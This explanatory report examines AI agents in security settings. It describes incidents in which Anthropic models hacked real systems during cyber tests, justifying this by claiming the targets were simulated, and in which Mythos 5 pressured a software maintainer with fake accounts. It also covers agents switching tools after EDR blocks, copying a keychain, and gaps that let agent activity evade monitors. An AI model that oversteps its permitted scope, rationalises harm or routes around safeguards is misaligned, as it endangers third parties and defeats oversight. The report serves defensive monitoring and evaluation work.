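- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic has studied this incident in less depth.

Anthropic first described the three incidents in its July disclosure as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think their targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement and said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

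The evidence for bias is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed the outputs the model had received, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the session from earlier points after editing what the model could see. At one of these points, adding signs that the target was real made the model acknowledge this possibility in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead with its plan in about 45% of replays with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet kept it from that plan, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model's belief that it was in a simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than a cause. However,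 Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and readings of the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence of a mismatch.

A single run can show little about how an agent will behave. In the incident, the research model stopped as soon as it realised that the target was real, but when Anthropic replayed the session from intermediate points, the model continued the attack in most of the replays.

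Session length also mattered. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic tried inserting a user message reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. An agent that obeys a restriction in a five-minute test may therefore ignore it hours into a real session. Malware analysts face a similar difficulty with samples that wait before acting.

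Anthropic had tested all its production models before release and did not foresee any of this. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. The company had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra practice at accepting that a task could not be done within the rules. The version without that practice did slightly worse on alignment tests, which was a warning, but the difference was no larger than the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now considers leaving out the practice a mistake.

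After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulated exercise with the missing features. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82%, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, which probably raised all three figures. The test is most useful for comparing models and for catching a repeat of failures Anthropic already knows about.

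An agent's written reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer of its test results. When Anthropic applied one of its monitoring systems to the Mythos 5 transcript, the system flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A tester who uses a language model to grade runs should probably have it grade the actions both with and without the agent's explanations.

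### Isolating the test

In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar argues that such incidents are mainly failures of containment. This correctly explains how the harm became possible, and Anthropic agrees that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. But containment failures don't explain why some models stopped and others carried on, which matters for agents that need internet access for their work.

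AISI had a similar incident without any misconfiguration, having deliberately given models internet access so that they would have the same tools as a human attacker. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI concluded that no real-world harm resulted. In the same month, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

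UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Malware analysts have long worked this way because they expect the sample to be hostile. Testers of agents had relied partly on the model's cooperation and, in the four Anthropic incidents, on a sentence in the prompt about internet access that nobody had verified. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute restricted internet access more tightly, began monitoring runs as they happened, and reconsidered the design of its evaluations before resuming most of its tests. Anthropic has added monitors that halt a run if the model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

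The four incidents suggest some easier precautions. Testers can try to reach the internet from inside the environment before each run. They can choose fictional names that no real company uses, state which systems are in scope, and give the model a way to abandon the task. They should also keep working credentials out of reach, which malware analysts can fail to do too. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies, which were running new packages in sandboxes to check whether they were dangerous. The leaked credentials came from one of those scanners.

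Isolation makes the results harder to interpret, because the model can more easily recognise a closed environment as a test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing bad behaviour in tests because the model has written that nothing is real. In their simulated replications of the AISI incident, Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

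## Why do coding agents set off rules written to catch attackers?

Testing before deployment leaves much of an agent's behaviour unknown, so the EDR software on the machines where it works has to catch some harmful actions. That software relies heavily on behavioural rules, because many intruders now use stolen logins and built-in tools instead of malware. The security company CrowdStrike classed 82% of its 2025 detections as malware-free (The Hacker News, 2026). Coding agents use the same tools under the same user accounts, for instance to install a missing package or log in to a website.

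### A week of Sophos telemetry

The most detailed figures come from *When AI agents look like attackers*, which Sophos, an endpoint protection vendor, published in July 2026. The study uses seven days of telemetry that Sophos' software collected from Windows machines in June. It covers rule hits from programs that an agent started, directly or through other programs. Sophos counted unique machines, so a machine where one rule fired a thousand times counts only once for that rule.

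Credential access made up 56.2% of hits on rules that blocked the action, and execution, meaning running code in ways attackers favour, made up 28.8%. Among hits on silent rules, which don't interfere with the program, evasion made up 38.5%, command and control (an attacker's communication with a machine they have broken into) 34.0%, and execution 11.1%. Sophos attributes the silent hits to the agents' network calls, child processes and the style of their commands.

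The blocking figures show where agents run into the rules Sophos trusts most, which may differ from what agents do most often.

Sophos does not report how many agent sessions took place or how many harmless actions they included, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the study. The 56.2% is a share of hits and doesn't mean that half of all sessions touch credentials. Sophos also doesn't report the number of machines, which may be small. Four rules produced the credential hits, with shares of 42.6%, 36.2%, 12.8% and 8.5%, which match 20, 17, 6 and 4 out of 47. The two main tactic shares likewise match 41 and 21 out of 73. Larger totals can round to the same percentages, but if there were so few machines, one popular add-on could shape the whole result.

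Sophos calls the study a first pass and considers the shift in its telemetry small so far. It also concludes that its protections are working exactly as designed, though it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. The individual cases are more useful because they show what the agents did.

### Why each rule fired

The rule behind 42.6% of the credential hits fires when a program uses the Data Protection API, a Windows encryption service, to decrypt data that a browser has saved. The service ties the encryption to the user's account, so malware running under that account can also use it to decrypt the data. MITRE ATT&CK's *Credentials from Password Stores* explains that attackers try stolen credentials on other systems and accounts. In Sophos's example, Claude Code was using GStack, a widely adopted pack of skills. While connecting the agent to a browser, GStack's browsing skill started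 PowerShell to decrypt the browser's data. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless browser automation, but still thinks the rule should have fired.

Another agent, Claude Code, behaved more suspiciously. In a session with permission prompts turned off, it shut down the user's browser and then started a Python script that read the browser's credential stores. It probably closed the browser because Chrome locks its cookie database on Windows while it is open, but password-stealing malware has the same reason to do so. Claude Code also listed the entries in Windows Credential Manager, where Windows keeps saved logins. The command it used shows account names but not passwords, and an intruder would run it to find out which accounts are worth pursuing. Sophos would have had an analyst phone the customer about the listing alone.

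The style of the agents' code triggered some of the rules. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch malicious PowerShell that hides what it does by assembling its text in an odd way. Agents now write PowerShell with similar formatting for harmless reasons, and Sophos has already adjusted the rule.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, set off a persistence rule when it ran a script that tried to put a second script in the Windows startup folder. Files in that folder run whenever the user logs in. Malware uses this to survive a restart, so the rule blocks all programs except trusted installers from writing there. The second script's name suggested that it would launch a conversion program, but Sophos did not have its contents and could not confirm this.

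### Switching tools after a block

OpenAI's Codex tried to download the Python installer from the official Python website, using a Windows utility that manages certificates but can also fetch files. Attackers often use the same utility to download files, so Sophos's rule blocked the command regardless of the address. Codex tried again a second later with a different destination for the file. Ten minutes after that, it tried several more variations, and within three seconds it had switched to another built-in download tool, which a second rule blocked.

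Sophos says this kind of switching separates an active attacker from a simple script. A simple script follows steps that its author wrote beforehand, so when a command fails, it stops or repeats itself. A person reads the error and tries another tool that would do the job. A run of different commands with the same aim therefore suggested that somebody was at the keyboard. A coding agent also switches tools this way because it sees each error before choosing its next command.

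The sign was never conclusive. Huntress' *Codex Red* describes an intrusion in which an attacker's script tried five download methods in turn until one succeeded. Whoever wrote the script had expected failures and included the alternatives beforehand.

An EDR block may also give an agent less information than a refusal from its own harness, which in Claude Code includes a reason. Sophos does not report what message Codex received, but a command blocked by security software may return only an error, which a model could easily mistake for an ordinary fault.

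Some security products become stricter when they suspect a live intruder, so mistaking an agent for one can lead to further blocks. Sophos's Adaptive Attack Protection turns on when the software detects a "hands-on-keyboard" attack, and then blocks actions that are usually harmless but that attackers often abuse. The feature's rules produced 4.1% of the blocking hits in the June data. In every such case that Sophos examined, the agent was trying to run a program with a low reputation score, and none of the programs appeared malicious. A program that an agent has just compiled would have a low score, because no other machine has it. Sophos does not identify the programs or say what turned the feature on, so it is unclear whether an earlier false alarm about the agent led to these blocks.

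### How many of the alerts matter

Sophos examined selected cases and did not publish an outcome for every hit. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 16.9 million alerts from customers of Intezer, which sells automated alert triage, and found that about 73,000 (0.43%) involved AI. Fishbein classed 94.1% of these as noise, 5.8% as unsafe use and 0.02% as real attacks. The monthly number of AI-related alerts rose by 685% between February and June 2026.

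On those figures, the alerts' precision is about 0.02% if only attacks count as harmful, and nearly 6% if unsafe use counts too. The 73,000 alerts include some about emails and sign-ins, so neither figure measures the precision of endpoint rules alone. The attacks Fishbein confirmed were phishing messages that used AI companies' names as bait, and none was a compromise by a customer's own agent. For the endpoint rules that fired most often on AI activity, between 77% and 99% of alerts were harmless.

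A rule for ClickFix, an attack in which a web page persuades someone to paste in a malicious command, was an exception, with only 37% of its alerts harmless. But the rule often fired on agents that a developer had started with permission prompts turned off, which Fishbein counts as a risk in itself. A team that considers that setting acceptable would count many more of the same alerts as harmless.

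Severity ratings were a poor guide to which alerts were real attacks. One rule at one customer produced 55% of the AI-related alerts that Intezer's system rated critical. The rule flagged the use of a Windows file-unpacking tool as a sign that an attacker was moving software between machines, but a coding agent was only using the tool to set up a shell environment.

Attacks make up a larger share of the cases that reach a human analyst. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews 86 cases that the company's analysts had tagged as AI activity in the year to June 2026. Of these, 25 were harmless developer tools setting off behavioural rules, 34 were real attacks, and 27 only contained an AI keyword. The proportion of attacks is far higher than Intezer's, probably because analysts open a case only after most of the harmless alerts have been discarded.

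Real and harmless alerts can also come from one machine at the same time. Huntress, which monitors customers' computers for intrusions, investigated a Linux machine that at least two groups of attackers had broken into. Its owner was using Codex to build web applications and, later, to fight the infection. Codex set off one alert by checking whether an application on the machine was responding. The command combined several steps in one line and hid its output, and an intruder looking for local services might have written a very similar one. Huntress's analysts needed Codex's session logs, the chat history and matching timestamps to tell Codex's commands from the attackers'. If they had silenced alerts because the owner used a coding agent, they could have missed a theft of SSH keys and cloud credentials.

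### A tunnel and a launcher on a Mac

In August 2026, Elastic, another seller of endpoint protection, published an investigation that shows how much telemetry can reveal without establishing what happened. On 23 July, a domain with a poor reputation and a group of related behavioural alerts separately led Elastic's investigators to the same developer's Mac.

The Mac had been producing alerts for three days. On 20 July, the security software flagged VPN and tunnelling programs as malicious, a label that commercial products of this kind sometimes attract. On 21 July, a Python script contacted an analytics service, apparently to retrieve data. The number of programs started by AI tools jumped on 22 July. Then, on 23 July, a Claude Code session with reduced permission prompts did the following:

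- **Sent credentials to a tunnel address.** A shell under the agent kept requesting a login page at a temporary public address until the page responded. It then submitted a username and password and retrieved a summary of spending.
- **Published a local service.** The session started a Cloudflare program that makes a service on a laptop available to the internet. The laptop opens an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which assigns a public address and passes visitors' requests back through that connection, so nobody has to open the firewall.
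- **Installed a persistent launcher.** The session set up several LaunchAgents, which are files that tell macOS to start a program automatically. Their names suggested that they kept an application and its tunnels running. One ran every minute as a watchdog, and the session then checked that the public login page still worked.

Separate rules fired on the unusual network addresses, the launcher and a search for related processes, but no single rule covered the whole sequence.

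An analyst could read this activity as a developer using an agent to reach a private dashboard remotely. The dashboard reported spending and advertising figures, the agent tested the login, and the launchers kept everything running. The analyst could also read it as an intruder working through a trusted program, since the repeated requests resemble malware checking for commands, the tunnel could provide a way back into the machine, and the launchers could keep that tunnel available after a restart.

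Both readings predict the same events, so the telemetry was not enough to choose between them. The tunnel address's bad reputation was little help, since thousands of unrelated customers use addresses under the same provider's domain. A Russian status word in the commands might suggest a foreign attacker or just a Russian-speaking developer. Elastic had not captured the exact options of the tunnel command, and the session had discarded the responses to its login checks. Settling the question would require knowing whether the developer owned the dashboard and had asked for public access to it, and EDR records neither fact.

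The innocent explanation seems more likely to me than it would to an analyst who saw only one of the alerts, because the launchers' names belonged to one application and the project folder contained another tunnelling program. But an intruder could have taken over an existing project. Either way, the laptop had an administration page open to the internet and a password in its recorded commands, and the setup would survive a restart.

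### Which rules to tune and which to keep

A security team can sort the rules by asking whether the result of the flagged activity would still worry them after the developer confirmed that the agent was responsible. If it would, the rule should keep firing. Otherwise, the rule was reacting to how the agent did the work, and the team can tune it.

| What the rule catches | What an agent was doing | Treatment |
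|---|---|---|
| Oddly formatted PowerShell | Writing ordinary scripts | Tune |
| Programs started by an AI tool | Routine commands, such as checking a project's status | Record silently, as context for other alerts |
| Ransomware-like installer behaviour | Installing or updating a signed AI product | Tune, after checking the signature |
| Downloads through built-in tools | Fetching a known installer | Tune only for trusted sources and files |
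| Decrypting a browser's saved data | Automating a browser | Keep |
| Listing or copying stored credentials | Looking for a login or token | Keep, except for the agent's own token |
| Tunnels to the public internet | Sharing a local application | Keep |
| Programs that start automatically | Keeping an application running | Keep |

Sources disagree most about downloads. The Hacker News counts an agent's repeated download attempts as noise that a team can usually ignore. Sophos lists cycling through built-in download tools among the behaviors that remain suspicious no matter who does them. The source and the file matter more than the number of attempts. Codex was trying to download a well-known installer from its official site. In a case from Elastic, Claude Code fetched an unsigned program over an unencrypted connection and tried to remove the mark that makes macOS check downloaded files.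 An exception that covered both cases would be too broad.

Exceptions to credential rules need to be just as narrow. Claude Code reads its own access token from the macOS keychain, the system's store of passwords and keys, and Elastic notes that this is documented behaviour. But one agent in Fishbein's data needed a few stored credentials and copied the entire keychain into a temporary file, briefly exposing every secret in it. An exception for all keychain access by agents would have hidden this. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* rule detects AI tools that read credentials, keys or browser data. On Windows, it exempts the Claude application only for reading one particular file in the application's own folder.

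The Hacker News suggests, among other things, tying exceptions to the agent's process, its working folder or the reputation of a download. Exempting everything that a known agent starts would remove most of the noise, but the process alone is a weak basis for an exception because it stays the same after a prompt injection. A file name is even weaker evidence, since one of the attacks in Sophos's casework used a malware loader named after Claude's own program. Whether a monitor can reliably recognise an agent's activity is a separate problem, but a copied keychain would still be a risk even if it could.

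Elastic also has a rule that does the opposite, adding a further alert when the process that triggered an endpoint alert descends from an AI tool. The analyst keeps the original finding and can see where to look next.

Teams can also watch for the setting that removes permission prompts, which appeared in both the Sophos and Elastic cases. Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* fires when an agent starts with such an option. Elastic considers deliberate use in an approved sandbox a likely false positive, and tells analysts to check whether the session was on a developer's own workstation and what the agent started afterwards.

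## Can a monitor tell which activity comes from an agent?

A security team can write an exception for an agent only if its monitoring software can recognise the agent's activity. Hernández and Lo Prete had to solve this problem before any of their agent-specific rules would work. The exception may hide an attack if the software wrongly attributes another program's activity to the agent, and false alarms continue if the software fails to recognise the agent.

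### The agent loop as the kernel records it

In the ten-second session that Hernández and Lo Prete captured, the harness contacted the model's service after each shell exited and before starting the next. The kernel's record therefore alternates between network traffic and short bursts of about 13 program launches. There are presumably that many because one command can start several other programs.

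Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all follow this pattern, but they look different at the top of the process tree. Claude Code runs on a bundled copy of Bun, a JavaScript runtime, and Codex is a standalone program with its own file path. Gemini CLI is a script that runs on the machine's shared copy of Node.js, another JavaScript runtime, so the path of the running program doesn't distinguish it from other Node.js scripts. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore had to work out each agent's installation paths and process ancestry separately.

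A list of known installations cannot cover an agent that someone wrote themselves. Canale and Soulis compared the traces left by Claude Code and by a short Python script that behaved the same way. Besides its running process, Claude Code left an installed package, an editor extension, configuration folders and a dated history. The script left only a network connection and a shell. A monitor has to look at what agents do to find ones like this script.

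### The behavioural-twin argument

Canale and Soulis argue that behaviour alone is not enough. They divide what a monitor can observe about a running program *p* into two parts:

x(p) = (β(p), ι(p))

The identity part, ι(p), contains every string that identifies a product or service, such as the name of a publisher, package or internet host. The behaviour part, β(p), contains everything else, including the shape of the process tree and the number, timing and volume of network connections. Generic names such as `python.exe` count as behaviour, since they don't reveal which product is running.

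Two programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b). Let *f* be any detector that uses only β. Then

f(a) = f(b)

because *f* receives the same input both times. If *a* is an agent and *b* is not, the detector either misses *a* or falsely flags *b*.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that the proof is trivial. Its relevance depends on whether twins exist, and they are easy to construct. For example, a script that polls a model's service and passes commands to a shell becomes ordinary automation when the service's address is replaced with that of a package index. Everyday software can come close too. The command `npm install`, which developers use to add JavaScript packages, downloads files over an encrypted connection and runs installation scripts through a shell.

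A better detector might still be able to tell real agents from real automation. For example, a model's answer arrives as a stream of small pieces, and the agent's next command follows soon after the stream ends. Canale and Soulis accept that such timing counts as behaviour under their definition, and that they tested only simpler rules.

Research on encrypted traffic suggests that timing helps identify AI services. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used the size and timing of encrypted packets to identify which of 50 agents a person was using. They reached an F1 score of 0.866, a measure that combines precision with the share of cases found and has a maximum of 1. The median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents missing from the training data. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis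 Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) told ten language models apart with 97.7% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 10%. But both teams compared AI services with one another, while a monitor on a laptop has to separate agents from package managers and build tools, which may be harder.

An agent's specific choices are another possible clue. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) tries to infer the model and harness behind an attacking agent from details such as the username and password it picks at a login. The wording of shell commands might help identify coding agents in the same way, although developers also paste in commands that a model wrote.

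### A test on one workstation

Canale and Soulis tested their argument with Agent Detector, an open-source Windows tool they built. Its main rule looks for a process that connects to a known model service and has a shell among its children or grandchildren. The tool identifies the service from address ranges that some providers reserve for it, or from the DNS cache, where Windows keeps the internet names it has recently looked up. Other rules look for local models, MCP servers and settings that redirect an agent to a different service.

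The test included 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not agents (such as an MCP server on its own) and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every five seconds with an invalid key and sent a harmless command to a shell. Three of the harmless workloads matched these agents but contacted the Python package index, the npm registry or Microsoft Graph. Five were ordinary developer tasks, and one was a loop of `git` commands that had inherited an AI-related setting.

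Canale and Soulis ran everything five times with an ordinary user's permissions and compared Agent Detector with three simpler detectors. The table shows how many items each detector flagged in most runs.

| Detector | What it looks for | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Program names of known agents | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
| Interpreter rule | Python, Node.js or similar, with an encrypted web connection and a shell below it | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
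| Any-process rule | Any program with such a connection and shell | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | Identity of the service, combined with behaviour and settings | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and `npm install`. They missed an agent that used a model on the same machine and another that drove a browser and never started a shell. The interpreter rule missed a third agent, which ran on a renamed copy of Node.js. Outside the prepared tests, the any-process rule correctly flagged a real copy of Claude Code on the workstation, but it also flagged the VS Code editor and Windows Explorer.

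Agent Detector's perfect score is less impressive than it looks. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of its rules after earlier runs, in which it had flagged the `git` loop and missed four agents whose providers share addresses with unrelated websites, so those five cases can't show how it handles unfamiliar programs. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and when Canale and Soulis repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed one of these every time. The 95% confidence interval for its precision is 0.74 to 1.00, which overlaps those of the behavioural rules.

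The result for the twins is more reliable because it follows from the data available to each detector. However, the synthetic agents never received a streamed answer because their keys were invalid, so the experiment does not show whether timing could separate real agents from real automation.

The test also favoured Agent Detector by scanning within seconds of each agent's launch, whereas in normal use it scans once an hour. To see how much the timing matters, Canale and Soulis scanned an intermittent agent 40 times at random moments. The agent called its model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds after each call. Agent Detector reported it in 15 of the 40 scans, or 38%.

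Connections that stayed open caused a different problem, because the names in the DNS cache expire. In trials with four providers that use shared addresses, Agent Detector could not attribute any connection after 295 seconds, although every agent was still connected. For OpenAI's service, it could attribute connections for at most 55 seconds. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to such a provider. It would also miss most agents that run for only a few seconds.

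EDR records events continuously, so it could avoid most of these timing failures. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule for any process that looks up a model service's name and then starts a shell, but they did not test it. Continuous recording would not help with an agent that sends its requests through an unlisted relay, a server that forwards them to the model. Agent Detector missed one such agent because nothing identified the service. The behavioural rules caught it, but they would have flagged its twin too.

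### Where process-tree attribution breaks down

Once a monitor has found an agent's main process, it can attribute all of that process's descendants to the agent, which is how Sophos selected the rule hits in its June data. This method caused a problem for Canale and Soulis because they used an AI coding agent to run their experiment. Agent Detector attributed one test's MCP server to that coding agent, which was in fact the server's ancestor. They fixed this by starting each test through a launcher that exited immediately, leaving the test with no running ancestor. An agent that starts a background program through a short-lived script can break the link between itself and the program in the same way, even without trying to hide. EDR software can often restore the link if it recorded each launch as it happened.

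An agent's activity is harder to distinguish when the agent shares a program with other software. Some agents run inside VS Code's extension host, a Node.js process that also runs other extensions, and VS Code runs the developer's own terminal too. An exception for all of VS Code's descendant processes would also cover commands that the developer typed and commands from an unrelated malicious extension.

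Virtual machines can hide an agent's activity altogether. None of the detectors detected a test agent inside WSL 2, a Windows feature that runs Linux in a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* describes a similar gap in Cowork, the company's agent for general computer work. In local sessions, the agent loop runs on the user's device, but shell commands run in a virtual machine. This protects the device, but EDR cannot inspect the virtual machine "by design". Cowork sessions now run on Anthropic's servers by default, where the customer's EDR cannot observe the commands. Linux containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel-level monitor can observe their processes. However, a background service usually starts the containers, so the process tree may lead to that service instead of the agent that requested the container.

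Scheduled jobs also separate activity from the agent in time. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a compromised agent that writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux scheduler. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to the attacker. The agent may have exited by then, and cron was never its descendant process. Jobs with an innocent purpose can cause the same confusion. On the Mac that Elastic investigated, a tunnelling program first appeared under a shell and later under launchd, the macOS service that starts background programs.

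Bao and colleagues address this by attaching a label to each exchange with the model, which the kernel then passes along. A child process inherits the label from its parent, a file receives it from the process that writes to it, and any program that later opens the file receives it too. When cron opened the script, the label connected the attack to the original request. In a second test, the label linked a session that planted a malicious instruction in a file of standing instructions to a later session that obeyed it. The monitoring slowed three programming tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

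These were two case studies, and Bao and colleagues did not measure how often a label reaches the wrong program or misses the right one. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method and reconstructed the expected chain in all 30 runs on each of four set-ups. Every run followed the same prepared scenario, so this is better evidence of consistency than of accuracy. Their labels disappear when the machine restarts, which is when many persistent jobs start again.

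Labels can also spread too widely. In Cui and colleagues' system, any program that reads a labelled file acquires the label, so if an agent writes most of a project's code, the developer's editor and compiler would soon be labelled too. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label with each independent prompt, but they still list the spread as an open problem.

### What identity cannot show

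A program can also have a false identity. An early version of Agent Detector read the publisher's name from a program's digital signature without verifying the signature, so anyone could have passed off a program as a known vendor's agent. Canale and Soulis fixed this. They also hope that agents will one day identify themselves in a standard way. This would help with cooperative agents, but malware could pass as one unless the monitor could verify the identification.

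Even a correct identification may be too coarse. A Microsoft preview feature finds agents from a fixed list and defines each one as a combination of user, device and agent type. If one person runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on the same laptop, it appears as a single agent. That is fine for an inventory, but it doesn't show which session, and therefore which request, led to an action. Microsoft checks for prompt injection separately, which is necessary because a hijacked agent is still identified as the same agent.

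Bao and colleagues point out that whether adding a cron job is harmless or malicious depends on the request behind it. Suppose Claude Code schedules the same nightly backup on two laptops, but only one developer asked for it and the other asked for a single copy. The two sessions can match in both β and ι, so a detector that uses only those has to treat them alike.

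## Can a monitor tell whether the user authorised an action?

The two backups differ only in what each developer asked for. Malware analysts can usually stop once they have decided whether a program is malicious, because a malicious program should not be on the machine. For a coding agent that the organisation has approved, it is more useful to ask whether the user authorised the particular action. Qu and colleagues describe the risk as one of authorisation, not capability, because an agent can complete its task and still do damage in the process.

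### What telemetry leaves out

EDR telemetry can often show whether an action changed something or read something sensitive, which is one part of Qu and colleagues' definition of overeagerness. But it can't show whether the user authorised the action, because that depends on a conversation the sensors don't record. The operating system's permission checks establish only that the account may delete a file, not that the account's owner wanted it deleted.

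The conversation alone isn't enough to tell whether the user authorised an action. *Shall We Approve?* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, the standard command for this. In one project the command deletes only the build folder, but in another the project's build script also deletes the source code and its history. The user authorised only the first result, although the request and the command are the same in both projects.

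A monitor therefore needs information about what the user asked for and what the action will do, and then has to assess whether the request covers the action.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode tries to make this judgement before an action runs. The harness sorts actions into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** covers tools that cannot change anything, such as reading files and searching text, along with commands that the user's own rules always allow. These run without review.
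- **Tier 2** covers edits to files inside the project folder. These also run without review, because a developer can inspect and undo them through version control, which stores a project's earlier states.
- **Tier 3** covers everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and files elsewhere on the machine. A classifier reviews each of these.

Auto mode ignores some of the user's own rules because they allow too much. For example, many developers have told Claude Code to allow any command that starts with `python`, which in practice allows almost anything, because a Python script can do whatever the user can. Anthropic acknowledges that its list of these broad rules is incomplete. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a project's settings file can't turn on auto mode, so a downloaded project can't enable it for the user.

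The classifier is a language model. It first gives a one-word verdict, without reasoning, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it clears the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model receives the same material and reasons through it before giving a final verdict. Reasoning is slower and costs more, so Anthropic uses it only on actions the first check flags.

The classifier is instructed to compare the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. The block rules include irreversible deletion, sending data outside the organisation, turning off logging and skipping a review. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an order. Agents do confuse the two. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent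 overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, extended 100 real coding sessions with user messages that only asked questions. Of the three models they tested, Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next worst.

In the branch clean-up from Anthropic's incident log, the delete command would go to the classifier because it is a shell command. Anthropic expects the classifier to block it, since the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own laptop.

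### Why the classifier doesn't read the agent's explanations

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. The harness removes everything else, including the agent's explanations and the output of earlier commands.

Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it. It removes the output to protect the classifier from prompt injection. If the agent follows a planted instruction to send a file of passwords to a stranger's address, the classifier receives the command without the instruction, and the command looks unauthorised whatever prompted it. A separate scanner checks incoming text for such instructions and warns the agent about them.

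With this design, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when the explanations and output were included. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest harmful ones but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. EDR has roughly the same information as that version, which suggests that a team using telemetry alone to decide what to block would also block actions that users had requested.

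### Anthropic's error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

| Actions tested | Error measured | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

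The second check removes most of the false alarms but also clears some harmful actions that the first check had caught.

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant of these figures for an agent that is trying to help, and also the least certain. It represents about nine misses out of 52, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also find harder to detect.

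In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or a change to shared infrastructure, but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project), and the agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites the history of a branch. The request concerned the same work but didn't mention overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as standing permission.

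Consent is harder to check than danger because people seldom spell out its limits. Permission to delete one branch doesn't cover another, and it may no longer hold two hours later. The classifier has to infer these limits from a few short messages. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that fixed the problem without making the classifier worse overall.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes two changes that partly avoid the problem. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives the state of the project, so it has to guess less about what the command would destroy. Sending code or secrets to an outside destination is now in a category that the classifier should never approve, even at the user's request. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.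 For that category, Anthropic has in effect returned to an ordinary behavioural rule that applies whatever the user said.

### How many blocks are correct

Calculating precision from the March figures requires a base rate, which Anthropic did not publish. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are then harmful and 99,900 are harmless. The classifier catches 83 of the harmful actions and misses 17. It also blocks about 400 (0.4%) of the harmless ones.

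precision = 83 / (83 + 400) ≈ 17%

About five out of six blocks would therefore stop a harmless action. (The precision matches the miss rate only by coincidence.) This result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. If one action in 100 were harmful, about 68% of blocks would be correct. If one in 10,000 were harmful, only 2% would be. About one action in 200 would have to be harmful for half of the blocks to be correct.

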